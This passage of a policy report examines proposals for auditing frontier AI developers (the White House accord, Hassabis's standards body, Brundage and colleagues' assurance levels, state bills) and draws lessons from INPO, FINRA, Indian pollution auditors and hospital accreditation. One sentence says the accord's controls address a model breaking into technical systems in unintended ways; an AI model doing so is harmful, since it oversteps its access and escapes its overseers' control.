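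The government would give final approval to the body's standards, which would make them more legitimate but could delay them. Brundage and colleagues want the standards to set general, lasting goals while audit practices change with the technology. If only the goals needed government approval, auditors could adopt a new test for dangerous agents without waiting for approval. Correcting an incomplete goal would still require approval and could be delayed.

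Their paper also acknowledges that audits can currently establish little, and it grades them on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considers the top two levels infeasible for now. A scheme that began today would therefore have to take much of what a developer says on trust.

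Many of the paper's authors would benefit from a larger role for auditors. Some work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and others at the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. The paper lists these affiliations and says that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Their interest is a reason to scrutinise the recommendation for more audits, but less of a reason to doubt what they say about the limits of audits, since pointing out those limits does not help their business.

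In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the British government considered accrediting assurance firms but preferred to start with professional certification or registration for individuals. An accreditation body needs settled standards to assess a firm against, and few exist for AI. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports.

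In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The institute offers to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements. Developing practices before standards should make Britain less likely to accredit firms against a bad standard, but for now it has no formal standard that a frontier developer could fail.

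### The White House accord

American developers have agreed to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should know or test. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord has four layers. Each company is to put controls on its models during training and deployment, and an internal team is to check that they work. An independent external auditor is then to assess the controls, and an independent board committee is to make sure the company corrects the problems the auditors find.

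The accord covers more of a model's life than Hassabis's review, because its controls also apply during training. The controls should address cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model breaks into technical systems in unintended ways. But each company designs its own controls. The accord does not set qualifications for auditors, a test of their independence or a testing method, and it does not require publication of the results. It also contains no penalties and does not assign a federal agency to supervise compliance.

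According to CNA, the signatories have since agreed, on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. The auditor may therefore be in place a month before the standards are, able to examine and advise a company but with little basis for passing or failing it.

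Operators would have almost complete control over revising the standards. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the accord reserves no place at these meetings for deployers, auditors or the public. According to the accord's text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Duball interprets the accord as meaning that the United States will continue to rely on self-regulation for now (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

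### State laws

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, is one of the transparency laws that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a guide for companies by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would also require audits, but none had become law by late November 2026.

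The value of a compliance audit depends on the standard it applies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can tell whether the company kept its commitments but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, not whether those commitments were strict enough. Yearly audits also leave the same gap between visits.

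SB 813 is one of two California bills that deal with the organisations that check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. The attorney general could have withdrawn a designation on several grounds, including that advances in technology had made the organisation's methods obsolete. This ground is unusual, and it would not have been easy to apply, since someone would have had to show that the old methods no longer kept risk at an acceptable level.

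AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment is much weaker than accreditation, because an auditor can enrol without showing any skill, but the state would at least know who was auditing AI systems. Neither bill is among the state measures Tam highlights.

| Design | Who writes the requirements | Who checks | What failure costs | How the text changes |
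|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A new standards body | The body, federal agencies and national laboratories | Reputation at first, later the US market | New tests perhaps every quarter |
| Amodei | Congress and a federal agency | The agency or private testers it authorises | The government can block release | No timetable; new kinds of risk probably need new law |
| Standards Authority (planned) | A body that the labs set up | Auditors it qualifies, perhaps the authority too | No reported penalty | No reported schedule |
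| Brundage and colleagues | An "auditor of auditors", with government approval | Accredited auditors | Auditors face fines or loss of accreditation | Lasting goals, changing practices |
| White House accord | Each company | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | No penalty | Regular meetings of the companies |
| SB 813 (2025 text) | Private organisations that the attorney general designates | The same organisations | Loss of a legal defence | Obsolete methods can end a designation |

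### Incumbents who write rules for their rivals

Critics of these plans fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to protect established companies more than the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes this charge against Amodei. It argues that safety tests could keep open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, off the market, just as makers of branded drugs could design an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reached patients.

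The plan for the Standards Authority partly supports this objection. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They might then face rules that their competitors had written without them.

Hassabis's design partly addresses this problem by exempting models below the frontier, such as those of start-ups and universities, and by giving open-source representatives seats on the board. But a start-up loses the exemption once its model rivals those of the big labs, which is when the established companies would gain most from a rule that burdens it. A majority of independent directors would be a better protection, if enough can be found outside the industry. The people under discussion as scientific advisers to the Standards Authority included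 Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, and the overlap with the labs illustrates how few experts have no connection to them.

Even a rule that applies equally to everyone can favour one kind of company. Hassabis wants labs to deal with critical vulnerabilities after release. A company that serves its model from its own computers can change it for every customer at once, but a developer of an open model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The rule would therefore burden open developers more, but the danger it addresses is real for the same reason. Whether the rule counts as regulatory capture depends on whether the burden matches the risk, and one cannot tell that from the rule's wording alone.

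The leaders of Meta and Nvidia, who opposed the White House plan, also have an interest in the outcome, since both companies make money from AI. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's idea within a day. A sensible design would not depend on either side's motives. Brundage and colleagues suggest funding the oversight body from varied sources, giving people from outside the AI and auditing industries strong representation on its board, and letting several governments appoint and remove members.

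### Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor. The National Law Review accepts that such an auditor can still do meaningful work, but distinguishes it from one appointed by a government agency or another independent body. If there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit, an auditor that delivers a harsh report could lose a large part of its income. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that such incentives affect what auditors report.

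Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardising the terms on which companies hire them and imposing a waiting period before people move between labs and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. For example, a levy on all frontier developers could fund audits, with a standards body assigning the auditors. Companies might object that they could not refuse an auditor who also worked for a competitor, so the body would need rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

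Auditors also face legal risk, because a developer with far more money than they have could sue over a finding that damaged its share price. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to avoid the riskiest systems as a result, and favour limited legal protection for audits done in good faith. If the protection were too broad, a careless auditor could approve a dangerous system and owe nothing to the people it harmed.

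### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree on common rules may break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Standards bodies are not exempt. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), manufacturers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association with new members, who voted to keep a rival plastic product out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court refused the manufacturers immunity from an antitrust claim.

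Most of what the Standards Authority plans seems unlikely to cause this kind of trouble. A common format for incident reports, for example, doesn't restrict anyone's sales. The risk grows when members decide which models may go on sale, and it is probably greatest for Hassabis's suggestion that the body might coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs. A coordinated slowdown could be good for safety, but it would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products.

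The usual reply is that government supervision can make joint rules lawful. Congress could authorise the body by statute and define what its members may agree on. The September plan for the Standards Authority lacks this protection, because the companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. Officials know what the companies are doing. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, co-leads the White House's new AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). But informal approval would not bind a court, and a competitor that felt shut out could bring its own case.

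### Promises without penalties

A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, but the accord's defenders can point to other pressures to comply. Customers may ask for the auditor's conclusions, insurers may charge more without them, and a board committee that has received a bad written report will find it harder to claim ignorance later. Brundage and colleagues regard such pressure as a stopgap until formal requirements exist. The pressure is weakest when companies keep audit results secret, which the accord allows.

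The government also has some informal power. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told the labs to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. After the export-control order against Anthropic, the companies have reason to take such warnings seriously. But these warnings are not tied to any written requirement, so a lab cannot know in advance which audit finding would bring a government order, and an official could punish one company and overlook the same fault at another.

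A mandatory test would be more predictable, though it would not reach every developer. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. Exclusion from the US market would matter to a company that sells access there, but it would affect a developer that offers its model as a free download much less, because Americans could get a copy even if the model had not passed.

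## How operator feedback works in nuclear power and stockbroking

Two American industries have long funded the kind of body that AI developers now want to set up. Nuclear utilities fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects fault reports from every commercial US plant and turns some of them into requirements. Stockbrokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which asks its members for comments before it changes a rule and is the model for Hassabis's plan. INPO does much of its work in private, so most of the evidence about it comes from INPO itself, the industry's trade association and the federal regulator.

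### What INPO accredits and what it evaluates

The utilities founded INPO in 1979, after an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania damaged the reactor's fuel. INPO describes its work, as of January 2025, in the last part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors.

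Every organisation with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Members' chief executives sit on its board, and members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. Members also lend it employees, some for 18 to 24 months. INPO expected to borrow about 650 others for short assignments in 2025. An engineer who spends a week examining another company's plant returns to work knowing how that plant does the same job.

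INPO accredits only training programmes. A utility has to show that it trains its reactor operators, maintenance workers and other staff to criteria that INPO writes with the industry. A separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, then decides. According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with a senior INPO executive, the board has 16 to 24 members, drawn from the nuclear industry, universities, industrial training outside the nuclear industry, and NRC nominees. Five members hear each case, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities. The panel can renew a programme's accreditation for six years, put it on probation or withdraw it. Federal law requires plants to train their staff systematically, and the NRC checks every year that the accreditation process still meets that requirement.

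Peer evaluations cover the whole plant. Roughly every two years, a team from INPO and other utilities observes operations, maintenance, radiation protection and leadership, and watches control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. The largest of these visits involve 18 to 25 experts and follow the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The team gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. The plant receives no certificate for a good score, but a poor one leads to more visits and, in bad cases, a recovery plan.

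INPO keeps these reports confidential because it believes staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly to evaluators. The public therefore can't compare plants by their INPO scores. Anyone copying INPO for AI would have to decide whether candour justifies this secrecy, since outsiders can't rely on an accreditation unless at least some results are published.

### From one plant's fault to a requirement for all

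When something goes wrong, a member must report it to INPO. For the most urgent events, it must share a first record within six business days of discovery. It has about a month for the next category and 90 days to file a complete report on ordinary events. INPO staff screen each report and judge its significance. According to Gallier's interview, they have also begun using AI to tag reports by keyword so that similar failures at different plants are easier to find.

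If the lesson applies widely, INPO sends all its members an event report at one of four levels. Levels 3 and 4 only describe events and trends. Levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations, which become new standards that every member must meet. When INPO's team next evaluates a plant, it checks whether the plant's response has worked. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable route from audit findings to new requirements.

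Because of the confidentiality, outsiders can seldom follow an event all the way through INPO. They can follow at least part of one event, at the Byron plant in Illinois, because the NRC also pursued it and published its documents. On 30 January 2012, an insulator broke on the high-voltage line that supplied outside power to Byron's Unit 2. One of the line's three conductors came loose, and the drop in voltage triggered an automatic shutdown from full power, according to Power Magazine. The two remaining conductors then carried too much current. All four pumps that circulate cooling water through the reactor cut out, and the operators had to cool it by natural circulation, according to an NRC information notice (2012).

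More worryingly, the plant's safety equipment had stayed connected to the faulty supply. The NRC explained in a press release that the protection system could not detect the loss of one of the three conductors, so it did not switch to emergency power.

News of the event at Byron spread quickly. On 10 February, an NRC employee emailed the details in connection with another plant, Duane Arnold, and mentioned that INPO was understood to be contacting operators too (Feintuch, 2012, *Operating Experience regarding Byron Loss-of-offsite-power event*). On 27 July the NRC sent a bulletin to every plant asking about the design of its electrical system. The answers showed that every operating plant except Seabrook had the same weakness, according to NRC slides. Similar faults had occurred for years on power systems of this type, but their importance for nuclear safety was "not well understood", according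 to an NRC letter.

The same letter welcomed an industry initiative that committed each licensee to a plan and schedule for fixing the problem. This commitment was the changed requirement. The later check took much longer. The NRC closed its bulletin in March 2023, after evaluating and inspecting what the plants had done. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant were still to be inspected once they were running.

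The warning therefore took eleven days to reach another plant's contacts, the formal bulletin took six months, and the regulator took eleven years to close the matter. Some of that delay is understandable, because engineers had to design and install new protection for equipment that must never fail. The plants still existed in 2023, with much the same wiring, so the correction was still worth having.

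INPO can move faster when it acts alone. In 2017 and 2018 it sent teams of one fuel specialist and two people from other plants to sites where fuel rods had failed. It published the causes in mid-2018, and in 2019 a Level 2 event report set a mandatory standard for eliminating failures caused by debris. The new requirement came about two years after the first visits, and no outside body had to approve it. In 2024 INPO was visiting fuel factories to improve reliability further, so the standard evidently hadn't ended the problem.

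### Counting shutdowns

Plants also send INPO monthly performance data, some of which the NRC uses in its own oversight. The best-known indicator counts "scrams", meaning sudden shutdowns of a reactor. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines the rate as follows:

Scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor was critical in those quarters

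A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction. The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. A plant that had two unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours would score 1.75. Adjusting for hours stops a plant from looking safe merely because it hardly ran.

The NRC grades scram rates by colour. A rate up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. The agency set the first boundary at a value that about 95% of plants had stayed within, and based the other two on computer models of how accidents develop. A scram is usually harmless, but the yellow band begins where additional scrams would raise the estimated frequency of core damage by one in 100,000 per reactor per year, and the red band where they would raise it by one in 10,000.

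Plants submit the figures each quarter, and NRC inspectors verify them. *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* (2024), from Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, uses the same 7,000 hours. But the Canadian form covers automatic shutdowns, while the American indicator also includes manual ones, so comparisons between countries need some care even in an industry with agreed measures.

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1980. The median plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns (scrams) in 1980 and none in 2000, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI's count of all unplanned shutdowns, automatic or manual, fell from 285 in 1988 to 48 in 2019. The capability factor, roughly the share of its possible output that a plant could produce, rose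 from 62.7% in 1980 to 93.4% in 2018.

Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) already reported a fall of almost 90% in automatic scrams since 1980. Progress has since been slower and less steady. Shutdowns reached a low of 38 in 2017 before rising again, and INPO reports another increase in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record years. INPO traced the latest rise partly to feedwater, turbine generator and main transformer systems, and asked companies' head offices and suppliers to help correct it. A shared indicator helps because no single plant has enough scrams to reveal a national pattern.

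Indicators can also affect behaviour in unwanted ways. Some industry representatives feared that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor manually if they knew the shutdown would count against the plant. In response, the NRC tried out a replacement indicator for six months, but kept the old one after finding that the new one would probably miss some shutdowns.

The NRC checked its first set of indicators against 17 plants it had already rated. The indicators generally distinguished the worst plants from the best but were less good at sorting those in the middle. One of the plants rated "average" was Davis-Besse in Ohio.

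### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, during a shutdown for repairs, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the top of the reactor vessel, the NRC announced later that year. Boric acid from the plant's cooling water had leaked out and corroded the steel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hole was about four inches by five and six inches deep. It went through the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel liner. NRC inspectors found that evidence of the corrosion had existed since at least 1998 and that the utility had missed several opportunities to notice it.

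A task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the owner had not given safety issues proper attention, and the NRC had not put together information it already had. The task force also blamed the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry for failing to review and follow up relevant operating experience. Two cases of similar corrosion had become known in 1987.

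This is awkward for INPO, whose job includes spreading that kind of experience. If INPO visited plants as often then as it does now, about once every two years, its evaluators would have come to Davis-Besse at least once while the evidence was visible. Since INPO doesn't publish its evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether a team missed the corrosion, noticed signs of it, or warned the owner without effect. The scram rate would have been little help, because a reactor can run without emergency shutdowns while its vessel corrodes.

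The feedback loop worked after Davis-Besse. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior NRC managers endorsed all but two within two months. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion in pressurised-water reactors, in response to what it calls "several notable events". But reports from 1987 had already been available. Incident reports are of little use unless someone is responsible for checking, years later, whether each plant has acted on them. INPO's evaluations now include this check.

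### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

Nobody can compare American plants that belonged to INPO with plants that didn't, because every utility joined. The NRC also lists several measures of its own from the same period, including at least two resident inspectors at each site, immediate notification of serious events and more attention to the areas of greatest risk. Utilities had a financial motive to operate safely, too. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple scram at about $10 million.

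NEI credits the utilities' own culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and the use of risk estimates to decide what deserves attention. To estimate how much safer the plants had become, it took NRC models of six common plant types and replaced current data on equipment failures and initiating events with data from before the newer methods came in. The estimated frequency of core damage was 2.7 to 6.8 times as high with the older data. This supports the claim that better performance made plants safer, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. NEI also represents the companies whose record it was assessing.

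INPO offers more direct evidence. It says that in 2014 it noticed a worsening trend in serious engineering events and issued a Level 1 report, after which performance immediately began to improve. It says plant operations also improved after a report that followed a bad trend in 2016. These accounts are plausible, but INPO issues such reports when results are unusually bad, and unusually bad periods are often followed by better ones even without intervention. An estimate of INPO's effect would have to allow for this.

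INPO probably helped, though it is unknown by how much. It gave plants a quick way to learn from each other, and its evaluators could look at matters that federal inspectors normally leave alone, such as the conduct of head offices.

### Why utilities obey a voluntary body

INPO has no legal power to close a reactor. If a member ignores it, INPO's chief executive speaks to the member's chief executive and can then go to the company's board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. In the past, INPO has also had utilities appear before its own board, where the chief executives of other utilities sit.

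These executives have good reason to be demanding. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany abandoned nuclear power, although none of its own plants had failed. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO rests on the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear company. Utilities therefore have an interest in each other's safety that most businesses lack.

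INPO keeps its evaluation scores confidential, but it gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, which can raise a member's premiums after a poor evaluation.

The NRC backs up all of them. If INPO learns that a utility has broken a federal rule and failed to report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The NRC can also observe accreditation hearings and, with a member's agreement, some evaluations. Ho Nieh, who chairs the agency, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections. This is risky, because the threat of federal action may have helped keep that culture strong.

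### The start-ups of 2026

INPO's authority has depended on everyone taking part, and new companies may not. Camacho reported in April 2026 that nine firms were in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, and only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics thought it "too early" to commit while the NRC was still working out how to oversee very small commercial reactors. He said Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime.

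Only some companies were reluctant. Eleven reactor vendors were already in the supplier programme, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies. Many of the hesitant firms were years from generating electricity, so they had no operating events to report.

Still, the start-ups' reasons deserve attention. INPO developed around large conventional reactors, and some of its practices may not suit a small one. A start-up also has designs to protect from competitors. The industry consultant Scott Morris told Camacho that newcomers have not seen the gains in reliability that older members attribute to INPO, so its demands look to them like red tape. Place answers that an accident at any reactor would hurt the whole industry. If he is right, the start-ups would benefit from the public confidence that INPO's members have built up without helping to maintain it.

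### FINRA's rules and the SEC's approval

Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 of them. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, supervises FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties.

FINRA requires its member firms to report certain events, such as serious rule violations, within 30 days and to send statistics on customer complaints every quarter. Its examiners also report what they find in inspections. Committees that include people from member firms advise on possible rules. For a substantial rule change, FINRA often publishes a notice and invites comments, typically for about two months. Anybody may reply, including investors who have lost money.

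Once its board approves a rule, FINRA files it with the SEC, along with a summary of the comments and its response to them. The Securities Exchange Act then sets the timetable. The SEC publishes the proposal for another round of comments. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 if it needs longer, it must approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. Proceedings can extend the total to 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

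To win approval, a rule must be consistent with the Act, which among other things forbids unnecessary burdens on competition. If larger rivals have shaped a rule to suit themselves, a small firm can argue that the rule imposes such a burden. It may still struggle to be heard, because large firms have more time and lawyers to devote to writing persuasive comments.

The rule on home offices gives an idea of how long this process takes. When the pandemic sent brokers home in March 2020, FINRA took only days to relax some of its requirements for registering offices. In December it asked firms what they had learned. Many supervisors were still working from home, and under the existing rules their homes could count as offices that needed an inspection every year. FINRA filed a proposal to ease the requirements for these homes in July 2022, then withdrew it and filed a revised version in March 2023.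 The SEC approved the revised version in November 2023, and it took effect in June 2024.

The permanent rule came three and a half years after the request for comments. The SEC's review of the final version took less than eight months, and most of the rest was spent working out what to propose and then revising it. The temporary relief mattered more to firms in 2020, and it came almost at once because FINRA could suspend a requirement much more easily than it could write a new one.

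FINRA also re-examines old rules. Since 2014 it has chosen groups of them for "retrospective review", asked firms and the public whether they still work, published an assessment and then proposed changes where it saw a need. A review does not always lead to a new rule. One of the first, begun in April 2014, dealt with gifts. A longstanding rule stopped brokers from giving more than $100 a year to an employee of another firm, and inflation had eroded the value of that limit. In August 2016 FINRA suggested raising it to $175, but the $100 limit was still in force at the start of 2025.

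### Which conditions AI shares

| Condition | Nuclear power | Stockbroking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 22 INPO members | More than 3,000 firms | A handful of developers, but very many deployers |
| Technology | Reactors that run for decades | New products, but lasting duties to customers | Models that developers replace within months |
| Indicators | Agreed definitions and long records | Standard reports of complaints and finances | No agreed measure of safety |
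| Membership | Voluntary, with compulsory training | Compulsory for most firms | Voluntary |
| Regulator | The NRC licenses every plant | The SEC approves FINRA's rules | No federal licence for developers |

AI resembles nuclear power more than stockbroking in its number of developers. A few chief executives can meet in one room, and each would notice if another stayed away, so peer pressure like INPO's is at least possible. But utilities in different regions have often had little reason to compete, while AI developers sell similar services to the same customers. A detailed incident report might show rivals how a developer trains its models. A scandal at one lab might also send customers to another, which would weaken the kind of shared interest that holds INPO together. Deployers, like FINRA's members, are far too numerous for personal pressure, so a standards body would need routine forms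 and a way to sort them.

The pace of technical change is a harder problem. The Byron repair was still useful after eleven years because the plants had hardly changed. Few AI models will still be in use after three and a half years, the time FINRA needed for its home-office rule. An AI body could probably copy INPO's six-day reports and FINRA's quick suspensions of a rule, but either organisation's slower procedures would be too slow for any requirement that applied only to a particular kind of model.

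AI also has no equivalent of the scram rate. To make that measure useful, nuclear engineers had to agree what counted as a shutdown, collect years of data and build models that connected shutdowns to core damage. AI developers could begin with the definitions and the data. Connecting the data to catastrophic harm will take longer, because they have no accepted model of how such an accident would unfold.

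The regulator makes the clearest difference to whether companies take part. Reactor start-ups can decline INPO's evaluations, but Gallier reports that those applying for a licence under either of the NRC's two established sets of rules must meet the federal training requirement. INPO has therefore been discussing with many of them how to adapt its accreditation process. An AI standards body without a similar legal requirement would have to persuade each new developer to join, and developers with a lot to hide would have the least reason to agree.

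## Whether accreditation changes conduct: experiments and outcome studies

Other industries allow better comparisons than nuclear power, where every American utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members to compare with members. Economists have run a controlled experiment on pollution auditors in India, and observational studies have covered hospitals, certified companies and the factories that supply Western brands.

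Selection distorts most of the observational studies. If a certificate has no effect but well-run companies apply for it more often because they expect to pass, certified companies will still have fewer accidents than the rest. A researcher who only compares the two groups will attribute to the certificate a difference that existed before anyone applied. Researchers can adjust for what is in the records, such as a company's size, but records rarely show how careful its chief executive is. A lottery avoids this problem because, when chance decides which companies face the new rules, careful chief executives should be about equally common in both groups.

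### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran such a lottery with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

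Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Formal rules were meant to limit this conflict of interest. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could be barred from auditing. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

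The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The lottery placed 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
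4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the air-pollution limit for suspended particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range in which an invented figure would show compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

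The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

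About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that allows pollutants measured on different scales to be combined. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

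The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up had mostly been far above it. Honest audits seem to have changed conduct mainly where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

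The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results, since every plant under the new rules received all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some of the changes would probably fail alone. An auditor who received a higher fee without any re-checks could simply keep the extra money, and re-checks without assigned auditors would leave plants free to look for a lenient one. One clue is that reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. But the timing was not randomised, so anything else that changed at those plants then could also explain the jump.

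Duflo and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in other industries or countries. They also followed the plants for only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The new rules also did not stop plants from avoiding the system. Roughly three in ten filed no audit report in a given year, and the rate was similar in both groups.

### What factory auditors report

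Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied auditors who check whether factories follow the codes of conduct that Western brands impose on their suppliers, which cover matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them behind locked exits.

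The data came from one large auditing company and covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain their results.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
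| At least one auditor has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| An all-female team, rather than an all-male one | 6% more |
| A mixed team, rather than an all-male one | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | 0.14 more per audit |
| An auditor has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The visit is unannounced | No clear difference |

The effect of payment is in the same direction as in Gujarat but looks much smaller. This may be because the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had less power over its auditor than a plant in Gujarat did.

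The result for returning auditors creates a problem for anyone who audits complicated organisations. Managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditors back could save time because they already knew the site. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that longer assignments may suit clients that take a long time to understand. But teams with even one returning auditor reported fewer violations, so mixing old and new auditors may not fully solve the problem.

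Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors reported, because they had no equivalent of the engineers' re-checks in Gujarat. Auditors reported nearly three fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first, but the researchers could not tell from these counts whether managers had fixed the problems or learned what to hide.

### Hospitals

Patient deaths are easier to count than labour violations, and hospitals cannot negotiate the number down. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that a state agency inspected instead. Hospitals need one or the other to take part in Medicare, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and does not show what would happen without any.

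Lam and colleagues examined 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over. Among those with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if there were no real difference. They had set a stricter threshold of 1.25% because each of their four main comparisons added a chance of a false positive, so the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. The death rate after six kinds of surgery was 2.4% in both groups.

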